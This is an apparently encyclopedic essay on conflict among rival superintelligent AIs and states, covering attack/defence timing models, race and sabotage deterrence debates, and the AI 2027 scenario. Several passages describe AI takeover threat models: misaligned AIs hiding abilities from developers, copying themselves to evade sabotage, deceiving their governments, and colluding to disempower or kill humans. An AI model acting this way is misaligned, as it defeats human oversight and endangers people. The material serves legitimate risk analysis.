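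$$P(\text{leader wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_L + \mu_D - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_D^2 + \sigma_A^2}}\right),$$

where *μ* stands for an average, *σ* for a standard deviation, and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The first two rows below are the draft's examples. The third is an added illustration in days. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Example | Lag | Attack | Defence | Leader's margin | Chance that the leader wins |
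|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | +57 (3.3) | About 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | About 0.003 |
| Illustration | 30 (10) | 60 (20) | 20 (10) | −10 (24.5) | About 0.34 |

In the last two rows the leader is behind by nearly the same amount on average, but its chance is more than a hundred times greater in the illustration, entirely because the uncertainty is wider. The draft's near-certain answers depend on knowing each time to within a few days, and no one knows the times that precisely for machines that don't exist.

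The illustration also assumes that attack and defence times are independent. Two AIs with similar skills and hardware would probably be slow at both or quick at both. If the correlation between the two times is 0.8, the chance in the illustration falls from 34% to about 27%, because a slow defence, which helps the leader, tends to come with a slow attack.

### Whether attacking is faster than defending

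Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defending will probably take longer, and their evidence comes from computer security. Suppose a system has 100 equally well-hidden flaws. If the attacker finds one and the defender finds and repairs one, the attacker has a 99% chance of getting in, because there is only a 1% chance that they found the same flaw. If the defender repairs 95 flaws, an attacker who finds one has only a 5% chance, although one who finds ten still has about a 42% chance. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides have invested little, and defenders may gain it when they have invested a lot.

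A contest between new AIs might come before defenders have invested enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that offence may outpace defence at first, even in a technology that eventually favours defence. If the effects of the first attack are permanent, the follower doesn't benefit from defence's later advantage.

This reasoning is weak because the follower may not start from nothing. Its owners can repair flaws, disconnect computers and guard buildings before takeoff ends. The draft recommends such a head start as a way to shorten the defence time, but it could have a larger effect. In the first row of the table above, the leader attacks 6 days after its takeoff and the follower finishes takeoff on day 60. If the follower's owners had a sound defence in place 55 days before their AI was ready, the attack would fail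 despite the long lag. Two AIs from rival governments, each inside a military network, might start in roughly this position.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag between the leader and the next-best project to shrink as more projects compete, because the additional projects fill the gap. They expect it to grow if progress comes in unpredictable jumps. They didn't have the measurements of real leads that researchers have made since.

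### Choosing whether to strike

So far the leader attacks automatically. In the draft's first extension, it attacks only if it expects to gain. Let *p* be its own estimate of its chance of success, and let *V*, *F* and *N* be the values it places on victory, on a failed attack, and on leaving its rival alone. It attacks if

$$pV + (1-p)F > N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{N-F}{V-F}.$$

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that *V* would be far larger than *N*, because a surviving rival may get in the way or later become stronger than the leader. They put *F* a little below *N*, because a failed attack wastes resources. If *V* is 100, *N* is 30 and *F* is 20, the leader attacks whenever its chance of success is above 12.5%. The leader in the illustration has a 34% chance, so it would attack. If failure also meant losing valuable trade and suffering retaliation, so that *F* was −50, the leader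 would need a chance of about 53% and would not attack. If failure left it no worse off than not attacking, it would attack with any chance of success.

The follower's choice is easier. Being destroyed is equally bad whether or not it tried to defend itself, and defending is only a small loss by comparison, so it defends if there is even a small chance that this will save it.

This extension gives people more ways to discourage a strike. They could make the AIs depend on each other for trade, which would make failure worse for the attacker. They could build AIs that care much less about the distant future and so would value a few years of sharing the world nearly as much as ruling it. In the example, reducing the value of victory from 100 to 45 raises the chance of success the leader needs to justify a strike from 12.5% to 40%. They could also keep each AI ignorant of its rival's abilities,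 so that the leader is less confident of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider these measures more practical than trying to change the attack, defence or lag times directly. But people would have to apply them to the leader, and a project careless enough to build a power-seeking AI may not install safeguards against its ambitions.

The next extension lets either AI attack or defend. A follower's attack can beat a defending leader only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the defence time. In the illustration, the follower's chance of success is about 0.2%, compared with 34% for the leader. A follower that prepares an attack also has no defence if the leader strikes, and the leader can always strike earlier. The follower therefore has little reason to attack unless it is very confident that the leader won't.

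The leader could now choose to defend itself instead, but the draft finds that it would rarely do so, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that failure may bring sanctions and retaliation, but the timeline gives the finding some support if there are only two AIs and their speeds are equal. Counting from the end of its takeoff, a leader whose attack fails at *A* can have its own defence ready at *A* + *D*. A follower that survived by defending first can't attack until *L* + *D* + *A*. In the illustration, the leader is safe by day 80 and the follower's attack comes on day 110.

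### Not knowing who is ahead

The incentive changes more when neither AI knows which of them leads. Alexander's 9-tsiak is an extreme case, since it surrenders to a rival it has never detected. In the draft's version, an AI might be certain that the gap is six months but give itself only a 50% chance of leading. It then has more reason to defend, because its own attack is less likely to succeed and it is more likely to be attacked while it has no defence.

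The strength of these reasons depends on how much the AI values a shared world. Suppose the times are those in the illustration, victory is worth 100 and destruction 0. Suppose also that the AI believes its rival knows who is ahead and will attack if it leads and defend if it is behind. If survival alongside the rival is worth 50, the AI should attack only if it is at least 66% sure that it leads, so an AI that puts its chance of leading at 50% will defend. If shared survival is worth only 30, the threshold falls to 45% and the same AI will attack.

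If each AI predicts that the other will defend, neither is in danger, and each may be tempted to try an attack with about a 17% chance of success. With shared survival worth 50, a failed attack would have to carry a penalty of more than about 10 to remove the temptation. Uncertainty about the lead therefore works best when failure also carries a real penalty.

The leader's uncertainty about its rival's progress may also be hard to maintain. Laboratories announce their results, hire each other's staff and spy on each other, and a capable AI would read whatever they publish. If the leader can inspect its rival's progress, uncertainty no longer restrains it.

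### More than two AIs

The last extension adds more AIs. An attacker that wants to rule alone must beat each rival before that rival's defence is ready, and may have to divide its resources among several attacks. A failed attack may also provoke sanctions from more parties. Each AI also faces more potential attackers, so defence becomes more attractive.

If the leader has a 34% chance against each rival and the contests are independent, its chance of beating two is about 12% and of beating three about 4%. But the contests are unlikely to be independent. If all the rivals run the same software, one flaw may disable them all, leaving the leader's chance close to 34%. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AIs more varied. An extra rival also lowers the leader's chance less if it is far behind. Adding a rival that lags by 60 days to one that lags by 30 reduces the leader's chance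 only from 34% to 27%, because the leader has a 79% chance of beating the slower rival.

The draft has reservations about recommending more projects, because each one makes it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AI, or to find and disable such an AI before it acts. If the AIs are more varied, a method that makes one safe might also fail on the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about making failed attacks worse for the attacker and making each AI less sure of its position.

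### What changes when the assumptions go

Takeoff time cancels only because both AIs take equally long. If the leader needs *T*₁ and the follower *T*₂, the leader wins when

$$A < L + D + (T_2 - T_1).$$

A follower that copies the leader's methods may get through takeoff faster and so reduce the gap. If it is 10% faster, it recovers one month in a ten-month takeoff and six months in a five-year one. A long takeoff then favours several survivors, as Bostrom thought. The difference in speed can also favour the leader, for example if it sabotages the follower or has better chips. Making an AI safe may slow it down, an effect known as the alignment tax. If this slows only the leader, the follower is more likely to survive, and if it slows only the follower, the leader is more likely to win.

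The model also ignores how much more capable the leader is when it attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two formulas that would include this. In one, the chance of victory depends on the ratio of the two sides' computing power, and in the other on the difference:

$$\frac{C_1^{\,m}}{C_1^{\,m} + C_2^{\,m}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C_1 - C_2)}}.$$

Suppose the leader has 12 units and the follower 10. With *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, both formulas give the leader about a 55% chance of success. If both sides then grow tenfold, the ratio formula still gives 55%, but the difference formula gives 88%. Under the difference formula, growth raises the leader's chance even if its proportional lead does not increase. Takeoff speed also matters under the ratio formula, because a fixed lead in time becomes a larger ratio when progress accelerates.

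The assumption that the AIs will not negotiate is more controversial, since there is usually a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that both obstacles to such deals that Fearon described, private information and commitment problems, would arise between AIs. Any concession by the follower might even make a later attack easier.

This shows only that a deal could fail, and AIs that can inspect each other's code may be able to bind themselves to one. Without the assumption, conquest becomes less likely. The draft concludes that several AIs would then be more likely to survive, but they might instead agree to merge their values, which would produce a single successor without a war. The advice to keep AIs ignorant of each other also becomes doubtful, because the AIs need accurate information to agree on terms.

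Timing limits what negotiation could achieve. In the draft's six-case example, the leader has a 91% chance of being able to attack before the follower finishes takeoff. At that point the follower has no defence to bargain with, so its protection would have to come from its owners. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a bargaining model to conflict between AIs and people. He argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in such conflicts, partly because people struggle to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works. A leader dealing with its rival's human owners would face those problems too.

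The assumption that damage is permanent may be the least realistic, because people can keep copies of an AI offline and restart it. An attack that destroys every running copy may only delay the rival, which makes it more likely that several AIs survive. But a delay also lengthens the lag. If a partly successful attack sets the follower in the illustration back by 30 days, the leader's chance of winning the next round rises from 34% to 79%, assuming nothing else changes. The leader could suppress its rival with repeated attacks if it finds the restored copies each time.

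The model also assumes that a completed defence works forever. If each new attack instead had a 10% chance of getting through, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of twenty attacks succeeded. Removing permanent damage from the model while keeping permanent defence would therefore overstate the follower's safety.

### Would several AIs be safer for people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be aligned and can speak up for people. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

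If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. But one may not be enough, and the draft allows that humanity may need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs. With 100 AIs, people have about a 98% chance of being safe if at least 5% must be aligned, but practically no chance if at least 30% must be, because the number of aligned AIs will almost certainly be close to ten. In that second case, people would do better to gamble on a single AI.

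It is also doubtful that the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. If Hubinger is right that the AIs will probably be alike, ten of them would give humanity the same 10% chance as one. If there is an 80% probability that the AIs are all aligned or all misaligned and a 20% probability that their chances are independent, the chance of at least one aligned AI is about 21%. Goldstein's own work gives a reason to expect shared failure. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the claim that AIs will form goals that conflict with those of humans, and anything that causes such conflict in AIs generally would affect every project.

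Shared failure would also weaken an argument in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026), which holds that if one AI gains a decisive advantage, its developers must have aligned it perfectly at the first attempt. Having several AIs seems to allow for mistakes, but only if some of them don't have the same mistake.

A similar problem arises when alignment usually works. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, lists the dangers of a single controller, such as permanently fixed values, corruption and a single point of failure. But it warns that many AIs could put civilisation-threatening weapons in many hands, and that any of them might attempt a takeover. A reader replied that having several AIs increases both the chance that one is well aligned and the chance that one is badly misaligned. If each AI has a 90% chance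 of being aligned, a single AI is safe 90% of the time, but ten independent ones are all aligned only 35% of the time. If one rogue AI could ruin the world before the others stopped it, people would be safer with a single AI. The reader also suggested that AIs of unrelated designs are less likely to collude when people have them check each other's claims, so variety helps even if the AIs never fight.

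War between AIs could kill people who were not its target, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that frequent war could reverse their conclusion. A generous assumption is that people survive if at least one AI is aligned and no catastrophic war occurs. On that assumption, with a 65% chance of an aligned AI, several AIs are better than one unless the chance of such a war is above about 85%. With the 21% chance from the case of mostly shared failure, the limit is about 52%.

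The lag model gives some reason to expect war. Its AIs do not bargain, and in many of the cases where more than one survives, the leader has already attacked and failed. The draft describes the result as a long-term adversarial relationship. The safety argument, however, depends on AIs living together peacefully enough for aligned ones to protect people. An outcome with several AIs is therefore more reassuring if it comes from trade or a treaty than from a failed attack.

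Peace among AIs could also endanger humans. AIs that settle their differences might leave humans out of the settlement, and in Critch's production web people lose control without any hostile agreement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees. No person or institution rules the world, but humans collectively have power over chimpanzees. He concludes that the number of AIs in control does not determine how much danger people are in.

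Whether a settlement includes people depends largely on who negotiates it. If aligned AIs hold 10% of the power and could do serious damage in a war, the other AIs would have reason to concede something to them, which they could use to protect people. If no aligned AI has any power, people are in the position of the weaker faction in Alexander's darker case.

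## Whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate, 2024–2026

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader may strike before the follower has any defence. But if the follower belongs to China or Russia, that state already has nuclear weapons. From 2024, several writers asked whether the first state to build superintelligence could dominate even a nuclear-armed rival.

### The Gulf War as a precedent

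Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. He expected such a state to have billions of automated scientists and engineers that would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a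 few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in 2019, but later found that a lead measured in calendar time tends to shrink when everybody speeds up. He calculated that a three-month lead would equal 20 years of progress at the normal rate only if progress were 80 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner also gave reasons to doubt that the United States would keep a long lead. China had built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their algorithms or the finished AI.

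The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had already built its better weapons, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A state with a new superintelligence would have designs for weapons but would still need factories to make them. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build those factories, and he suggested that the state might win before the factories were ready by hacking or using small swarms of drones.

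Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought a superintelligence could find the quietest submarines, send millions of mouse-sized drones to disable missiles on the ground, and build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. As a precedent for missile defence, he cited an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300, the defence would need a more than 99.96% chance of stopping each one.

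Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even an early artificial superintelligence (ASI) could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. Governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and drones would probably miss some launchers. If an attack destroyed 95% of a 500-warhead arsenal and defences had a 99% chance of stopping each of the remaining 25, there would still be about a 22% chance that at least one got through.

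### Wars that better weapons do not settle

Most wars are limited, because governments commit only some of their resources and stop when the aim no longer seems worth more fighting. The coalition in the Gulf War wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped once it had, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on its war in Afghanistan, whose economy was about a thousandth the size of its own, before it gave up. It never thought Afghanistan was worth a total war, which it could probably have won.

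Sceptics conclude that technological superiority matters most in wars where a state believes its survival is at stake, and that such wars are rare. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" among technologists about how AI might transform deterrence.

These objections show that better weapons do not automatically bring political control. They are less convincing about superintelligence, because casualties, expense and waning public patience partly limited the American effort in Afghanistan. A robot army would reduce at least the casualties. A government that expects to lose may also give in without a war.

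Delaney separates a decisive strategic advantage, which lets a state beat any rival, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone because a war would interrupt its rapid growth or destroy one of its cities. Aschenbrenner says the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". That would be an overwhelming advantage, which requires a larger lead than a decisive one.

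Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal rather than conquer it. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits on the spread of the technology. This has the commitment problem that Fearon described, since nothing could hold the United States to its promise afterwards. Delaney considers building a rule into the AI that it must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block any successor without the same rule. But he suspects that the United States would not want to accept such a strict limit.

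### Why the race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race risks war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning country.

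The danger of war arises because a state that expects its rival's project to end its security has reason to attack before the project finishes. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the leader to avoid this:

- Its rivals may not understand what superintelligence would do. But then they are not racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- It may keep the project secret. This is difficult with huge data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
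- Its rivals may think they can still win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it could stop for six months, if necessary, to make its AI safe and still be ahead. A lead that long would also give China a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner himself warned that states would be tempted to disable a rival's data centres before its lead became permanent.

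Judging from history, such an attack is possible but far from certain. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could reply with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. A state would have more to lose if a rival's superintelligence threatened to make its existing weapons useless, which no one expected of a first Chinese bomb.

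*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the military premise makes loss of control both worse and more likely. It reasons that an autonomous system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's, and that a state could get far enough ahead only through a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop controls. The claim that loss of control would be worse is hard to dispute if the AI is a general agent, though it would not apply to a specialised missile shield. The case for its being more likely is weaker because a state might pull ahead gradually. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see this coming and intervene, and that discoveries would spread across borders. The second answer is less convincing if one project makes most of the discoveries and keeps them secret.

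The danger to democracy comes from the few people who would control the AI. Their advantage over foreign armies would also be an advantage over their fellow citizens, and secrecy would make them harder to supervise. Aschenbrenner warned that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would never have to fear a rebellion. An American president or company could use the same machines. This risk makes winning the race less attractive, but it may not stop anyone from racing. Someone who is sure that China will build superintelligence anyway may prefer a risk of tyranny at home to the near-certainty of foreign domination.

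Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then better on average if

$$10q > 2q + (1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

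A state that is only 12% sure its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too, so inspections need not be perfect. But this depends on winning alone having a low value. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* also includes an example in which racing is the safer choice. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it races. But the example leaves out war. If racing also carried an independent risk of ruinous war above about 11%, holding back would be safer. Whether restraint is rational depends on probabilities like these, which nobody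 knows.

### A threat to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that tried to turn AI into unilateral dominance. They propose using this threat to prevent a race, since no state should try if it expects to be sabotaged. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

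To stop a rival's AI project, a state would start with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Governments would also discuss their limits, allow inspections, and leave their own AI projects vulnerable enough for others to stop. The threat is mainly to make the project fail, rather than to take revenge as in nuclear deterrence.

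The proposal seems to require a recognisable threshold, a way to detect when a rival crosses it, a credible threat, and knowledge of who attacked whom. Critics doubted that states would have any of these. Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI may improve in small steps, without a threshold as obvious as a nuclear launch. For example, if AI made a country's researchers 10% faster each month, they would be nearly ten times as fast after two years, though no single month would stand out. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They add that vague limits can work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has shut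 down its power grid. But a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a laboratory could automate its research bit by bit without intending to threaten anyone.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, objects that full automation comes very late in the process, perhaps too late for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the step from full automation to superintelligence takes months to years. If that step takes only weeks, the threshold has to be earlier. MIRI suggests monitoring chip factories and large concentrations of computing power instead. These are easier to see, but restricting them would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

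Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers might put them underground or spread the work over many sites. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what the AI inside it can do, which even its developers often fail to predict. Inspections could help, but MIRI notes that states need a credible threat to obtain them, and can't know when to carry out that threat without them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories lax, so spies might provide enough information to get started.

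Governments may also respond slowly to what they learn. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the first foreign inspections came two years after a defector revealed illegal Soviet work on biological weapons. A state six months behind in building superintelligence could not wait that long.

The credibility of the threat depends partly on how much damage sabotage can do. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that *Refining MAIM* describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, and both projects continue more slowly. Researchers at RAND argued that the threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined state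 to spend heavily on protection. If the state ignored repeated warnings, others would know that it was seeking dominance and could consider stronger measures.

A delay may be more useful than MIRI suggests if the saboteur has an AI project of its own. If China is six months behind and delays the American project by six months, it catches up. The United States could restore its lead by delaying the Chinese project in return, which is roughly what happens in the exercises. Russia has no comparable project, so a delay would only postpone the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

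A state might also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution is unnecessary because sabotage stops the project whether or not anyone knows who carried it out. This is true of the damage, but the early attacks are also supposed to be warnings. The owner of a data centre cannot tell from an unexplained fire which country is worried or what would satisfy it, and might blame the wrong country.

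Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of that delay and a 25% chance that the United States also backs down.

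### Winning by growth alone

A leading country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether its economy could grow until every other economy was negligible. At present, national output doubles about every thirty years. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which then produce more output. Growth then accelerates, as in the *k* = 2 case of the equation for self-improving AI, and larger economies pull further ahead. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

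$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - aY_0t},$$

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *a* is a constant. The table shows what happens if the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3.3% a year at first, and if everyone else forms a single trading bloc.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 180 | 72 | 71% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
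| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Davidson says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. He presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot rise eightfold. If that ratio rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

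No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and eventually outgrow the others. It could therefore negotiate trade on terms that preserved its advantage.

Davidson is less sure that the leader could stop others from copying its technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German factory could use American AI to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. The American government would have to forbid many profitable sales to prevent this. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if a group of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

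A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become much rarer once AIs did all the secret work, because no human employees would be left to talk or spy. The reader thought that even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Replacing human employees would protect research better than products, since a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart.

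Even a company might come to dominate, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machinery doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected the first doublings to take about a year each, but later considered faster doubling more plausible if the software had already improved enormously.

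Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Other countries would eventually catch up as the leader's technology approached its limits, but by then a country with 90% of world output could have claimed 90% of the solar system.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, so his argument shows only that the leader need not attack anyone. Other countries would see their share of world output shrinking and might attack while they still could. In the table they still have 29% after twenty years, and some would have nuclear weapons. By then they might be more frightened than countries facing an uncertain technological race, because the trend would be visible in published statistics.

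### One power, several powers, or catastrophe

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* divides the possible results into unipolar outcomes, multipolar outcomes and existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered. The essay gives these rough probabilities:

| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Chance of both |
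|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe, and 50 percentage points of it come from attempts at a unipolar outcome because, according to the essay, a secret race leaves little time for safety. If every leading project attempted a multipolar outcome instead, and the chance of success stayed the same, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 25%. But these are one person's estimates, and a project forced to share power might be less careful than one that chose to.

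In one of the essay's unipolar stories, other countries discover a secret project but underestimate the danger and accept small concessions, which gives the leader time to finish. In one of its multipolar stories, they make the same discovery but demand a real share of control, and the leader joins a multinational project.

The essay calls an outcome multipolar even if all the nuclear powers build a single superintelligence together. If that AI could prevent any challenge, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, regardless of whom it served. An existential catastrophe could also leave one surviving AI or many. The essay therefore counts nations in its first two categories but says little about how many AIs there are or whether they obey anyone.

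### If the AI has its own goals

Aschenbrenner usually writes of superintelligence as a weapon that its owner will "wield". He acknowledges that people might lose control of it, but treats this mainly as a reason to want a longer lead. Katzke and Futerman count loss of control among the dangers, but their game has only two players, both of them states. Davidson assumes that a country's AIs will work for that country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a superintelligence would not be "a mere tool". Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the AIs themselves might be the victors, but their threat of sabotage is aimed at governments.

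A misaligned AI can exploit its owner's lead over rivals. If the United States is two years ahead of China, an American AI that escapes control has two years in which no Chinese system can match it. The lead makes the United States safer only if the country uses that time to find out whether its AI can be trusted.

Deterrence would also become less reliable. An AI that wanted to avoid sabotage might hide its abilities from its own developers. The government could then honestly deny that it had crossed the threshold, and foreign spies who read its secret reports would be misled too. Even if the government agreed to stop, the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere, in which case bombing a data centre would destroy one copy and warn the others.

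Sabotage might even make an accident more likely. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American AI, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting it with military tasks. A government that feared losing the race might use the damaged system instead of stopping to check it.

The economic argument changes most. Davidson considers the objection that one group outgrowing the rest sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a government could prevent such a split within its own country. But if AIs do more than half of the productive work and control what they produce, they could form their own bloc and stop trading with people. Human owners could prevent this only while they still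 controlled the factories, power stations and police. The AIs of rival countries might join the same bloc, and then people in the leading country would fall behind along with everyone else.

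## Treaties between rival superintelligences: AI 2027 and later scenarios, 2025–2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines the AIs of rival countries forming an alliance of this kind. The scenario follows a single timeline until October 2027, then splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending. In both, an American and a Chinese AI make a secret deal and build a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Humanity dies out in the race ending and prospers in the slowdown ending, largely because of who negotiates the deal.

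### A two-month lead

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people. A shortage of chips for experiments slows them down, but they still improve algorithms about 50 times as fast as human researchers could. DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is two months behind. At OpenBrain's pace, two months bring more than eight years of ordinary progress in algorithms, unless the discoveries run out first.

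Agent-4 is misaligned. It likes succeeding at research and treats its developers' rules roughly the way an ambitious chief executive treats regulations. OpenBrain's researchers find worrying signs but no proof. A committee of executives and officials then votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

### The race ending

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader, who now fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The American president turns him down because the United States is winning.

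In early 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and each government responds by giving its AI control of factories and armed robots. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with Consensus-1, believing it will want America and China to flourish. Its real goals are a compromise between those of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. People enjoy a year of great luxury. In mid-2030 they get in the way of Consensus-1's expansion, and it kills them with biological weapons and keeps scans of their brains.

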